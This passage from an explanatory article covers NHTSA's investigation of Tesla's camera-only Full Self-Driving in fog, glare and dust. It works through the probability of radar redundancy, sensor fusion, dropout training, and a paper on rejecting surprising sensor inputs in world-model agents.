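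NHTSA has not concluded that there is a defect. It still refers to an "alleged defect", and an engineering analysis is the last step before it either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). The nine crashes do not give a crash rate without knowing how far the cars had driven in such conditions. The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The regulator also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

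In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked which conditions the system can't recognise, how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the detector's training data. The question about training data implies that the detector is itself a learned model. If its only input is camera images, it may fail when glare produces an image that resembles an ordinary empty road.

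NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and what trade-offs resulted from changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking. Any such detector has to balance false alarms against missed cases. Suppose visibility is poor in one minute out of 500, and the detector catches 95 percent of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the clear ones. Only about 16 percent of its alerts would be genuine. Drivers may learn to ignore the alerts, but a less sensitive detector would miss more real cases.

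Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about unnecessary braking. The public may not see all the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response, so no public version exists. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis, with no recall or closure.

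Tesla has continued to change the software. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a method called direct photon counting eliminated the effects of glare on its cameras. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for test results and to identify the cars that have the feature. Version 15 of FSD began to reach some customers in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's claim that version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, a figure that is not specific to glare, fog or dust.

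### Would radar have helped?

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave for turning radar off. He said Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also said humans drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be the way to a general solution.

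Musk's first reason is plausible for a real system, because software that gives an unreliable radar too much weight can do worse than software without one. An ideal predictor would never do worse on average with an extra sensor, since it could ignore readings that don't help. The comparison with humans is weaker here, because people also drive badly in fog. But they can usually tell that it is foggy and slow down, and NHTSA is concerned that Tesla's software did not detect the problem in time.

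The main argument for a second kind of sensor is that it fails under different conditions. Jalopnik argues that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Many experts and competitors doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*, and the robotaxi company Waymo also uses lidar. Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. NHTSA has asked for all related material, but its letter does not describe the document's contents.

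In the earlier example, an image without a car left a 1 in 19 chance that glare was hiding one. Suppose the car also has a radar that misses one vehicle in ten, whatever the light. If neither sensor detects anything, the probability of a hidden car falls to

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9),

or about 1 in 181. A second camera that the same glare blinded at the same moments would leave it at 1 in 19.

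This does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. The NHTSA documents do not compare cars with and without radar in the same weather, although in the July letter NHTSA asks Tesla for any comparisons it has made between configurations.

### When two sensors disagree

A car with two sensors needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the camera puts the car ahead at 50 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and the radar puts it at 54 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. If the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, which gives the camera four times the weight of the radar:

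(4 × 50 + 54) / 5 = 50.8 metres.

This estimate is typically off by 0.9 metres, slightly less than the camera. The two errors together typically produce a difference of 2.2 metres between the readings, so a difference of 4 metres is not unusual.

Now suppose the radar reads 20 metres and the camera still reads 50. The difference is 13 times its typical size, so at least one of the sensors must be faulty. The weighted average of 44 metres is then likely to be wrong, whichever sensor is at fault. The software has to choose between the readings, and with only two sensors it can't take a majority vote. Acting on the shorter distance is the cautious choice, but if the radar often reports obstacles that aren't there, the car will keep braking for no reason. This may be the kind of problem Musk had in mind.

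With three sensors, the software can use the majority reading. If each sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time and the faults are independent, two or more are wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if two of the three are cameras and glare blinds both at once 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong at least that often. Agreement among sensors, like agreement among models in an ensemble, is weak evidence if they can fail together.

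Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues discuss this limitation in the 2026 conference paper *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. Engineers often install several sensors that measure the same quantity, compare their readings and shut off the faulty one. The paper does not rely on duplicate sensors, because the same unforeseen conditions would affect all of them.

Redundant sensors help protect against sensor degradation. They do not help when a hidden variable becomes more common, or when a proxy stops tracking it, unless one of the added sensors measures the hidden variable. Two cameras would both miss the ice in the mountain town, but a road thermometer might detect it.

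### Training with sensors missing

A model that has always had both camera and radar may fail badly when it loses one of them, even if the other would be enough. Sensor dropout prepares the model for this by blanking out sensors at random during training, so it has to learn to predict from many combinations of inputs. De Haan and colleagues hid inputs at random in a similar way to find out which ones a driver was using.

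If the training succeeds, the model makes the best prediction it can from the remaining sensors. For instance, a model that loses the sensor it uses to tell ice from water would go back to predicting a 97.1 percent chance that the car will stop on a shiny coastal road.

A failing sensor usually keeps producing data. A camera facing the sun still delivers an image, and the model will use that image unless the software identifies it as faulty and blanks it out. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that dropout methods typically ignore the question of which sensors have failed or assume that the agent already has this information.

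Dropout therefore deals with sensor degradation, but only if something else identifies the faulty sensor. It may also limit the damage from a broken proxy if the proxy has its own sensor that can be switched off, but a model keeps relying on the proxy as long as that sensor appears to be working. Dropout does not help in the mountain town, because the training recordings still contain the coastal proportion of ice.

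### Rejecting surprising inputs

Zollicoffer and colleagues use the world model itself to detect faulty sensors. Their warning signal is the divergence D(posterior ‖ prior) from the previous section, which measures how much an observation changes the model's forecast of its latent state. They call this divergence surprise, and in their simulations it rose as they added noise to the sensors.

The agent picks the set of sensors that gives the least surprise and acts on the latent state computed from that set. Training also uses dropout so that the model can cope without the rejected sensors. Six sensors can form 63 sets, so the agent uses a shortcut instead of trying them all. An exhaustive search gave similar performance.

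Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this method with DreamerV3 in the driving simulator CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They corrupted the sensors with glare, blocked views, delays and other faults, and gave the agent no signal that they had done so. The CARLA tests covered 72 settings across three tasks, with up to five failed sensors, and each result came from 15,000 steps. As sensors failed, the agent kept earning high rewards while the comparison agents did worse. With random pixel noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on that kind of noise. However, at least one sensor always stayed clean in these tests, and a car that has only cameras may have no clean sensor in fog.

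A second version of the method works with a single sensor, which is closer to Tesla's situation. The agent checks how well its world model reconstructs each image. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent tries a cleaned-up version of the image. If that fails too, it ignores the image and relies on its forecast until an acceptable image arrives. In 192 settings of a four-lane driving task, this agent scored highest for every type of noise. For all the agents tested, increasing the share of damaged images generally did more harm than making the damage worse.

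Relying on the forecast for a long time is dangerous because it drifts from reality. At 30 metres a second, a car that drives for ten seconds without using its camera travels 300 metres, and its forecast cannot include a vehicle that has just stopped in the fog. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that the agent could respond cautiously, for instance by pulling over.

The method also raised the average quality score of Cosmos, a model that generates video, on footage of a robot pouring. The score rose from 0.755 to 0.810 with the noise level set to damage 75 percent of the input, and from 0.726 to 0.809 with glare. These scores measure the quality, consistency and smoothness of the generated video, so they don't show whether an agent would make better decisions with it.

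Rejecting surprising inputs addresses sensor degradation only if the damaged readings look unusual. In the mountain town, images of a shiny road or a road with cleared verges are ordinary. The readings become surprising only when the car starts to slide, and a rule that discards surprising readings might then reject the sensor that detected the slide.

The same rule can choose the wrong sensor in glare. Suppose a world model gives a 95 percent probability that the road ahead is clear. A blinded camera shows an empty road, while a working radar detects a stopped car. Fully accepting the camera's reading would produce only 0.07 bits of surprise, and fully accepting the radar's would produce 4.32 bits, so the rule would keep the camera and reject the radar. Zollicoffer and colleagues let a designer mark certain sensors as required, so the agent can never discard them. This would protect the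 radar's reading, but only if the designer knew beforehand to trust the radar in glare.
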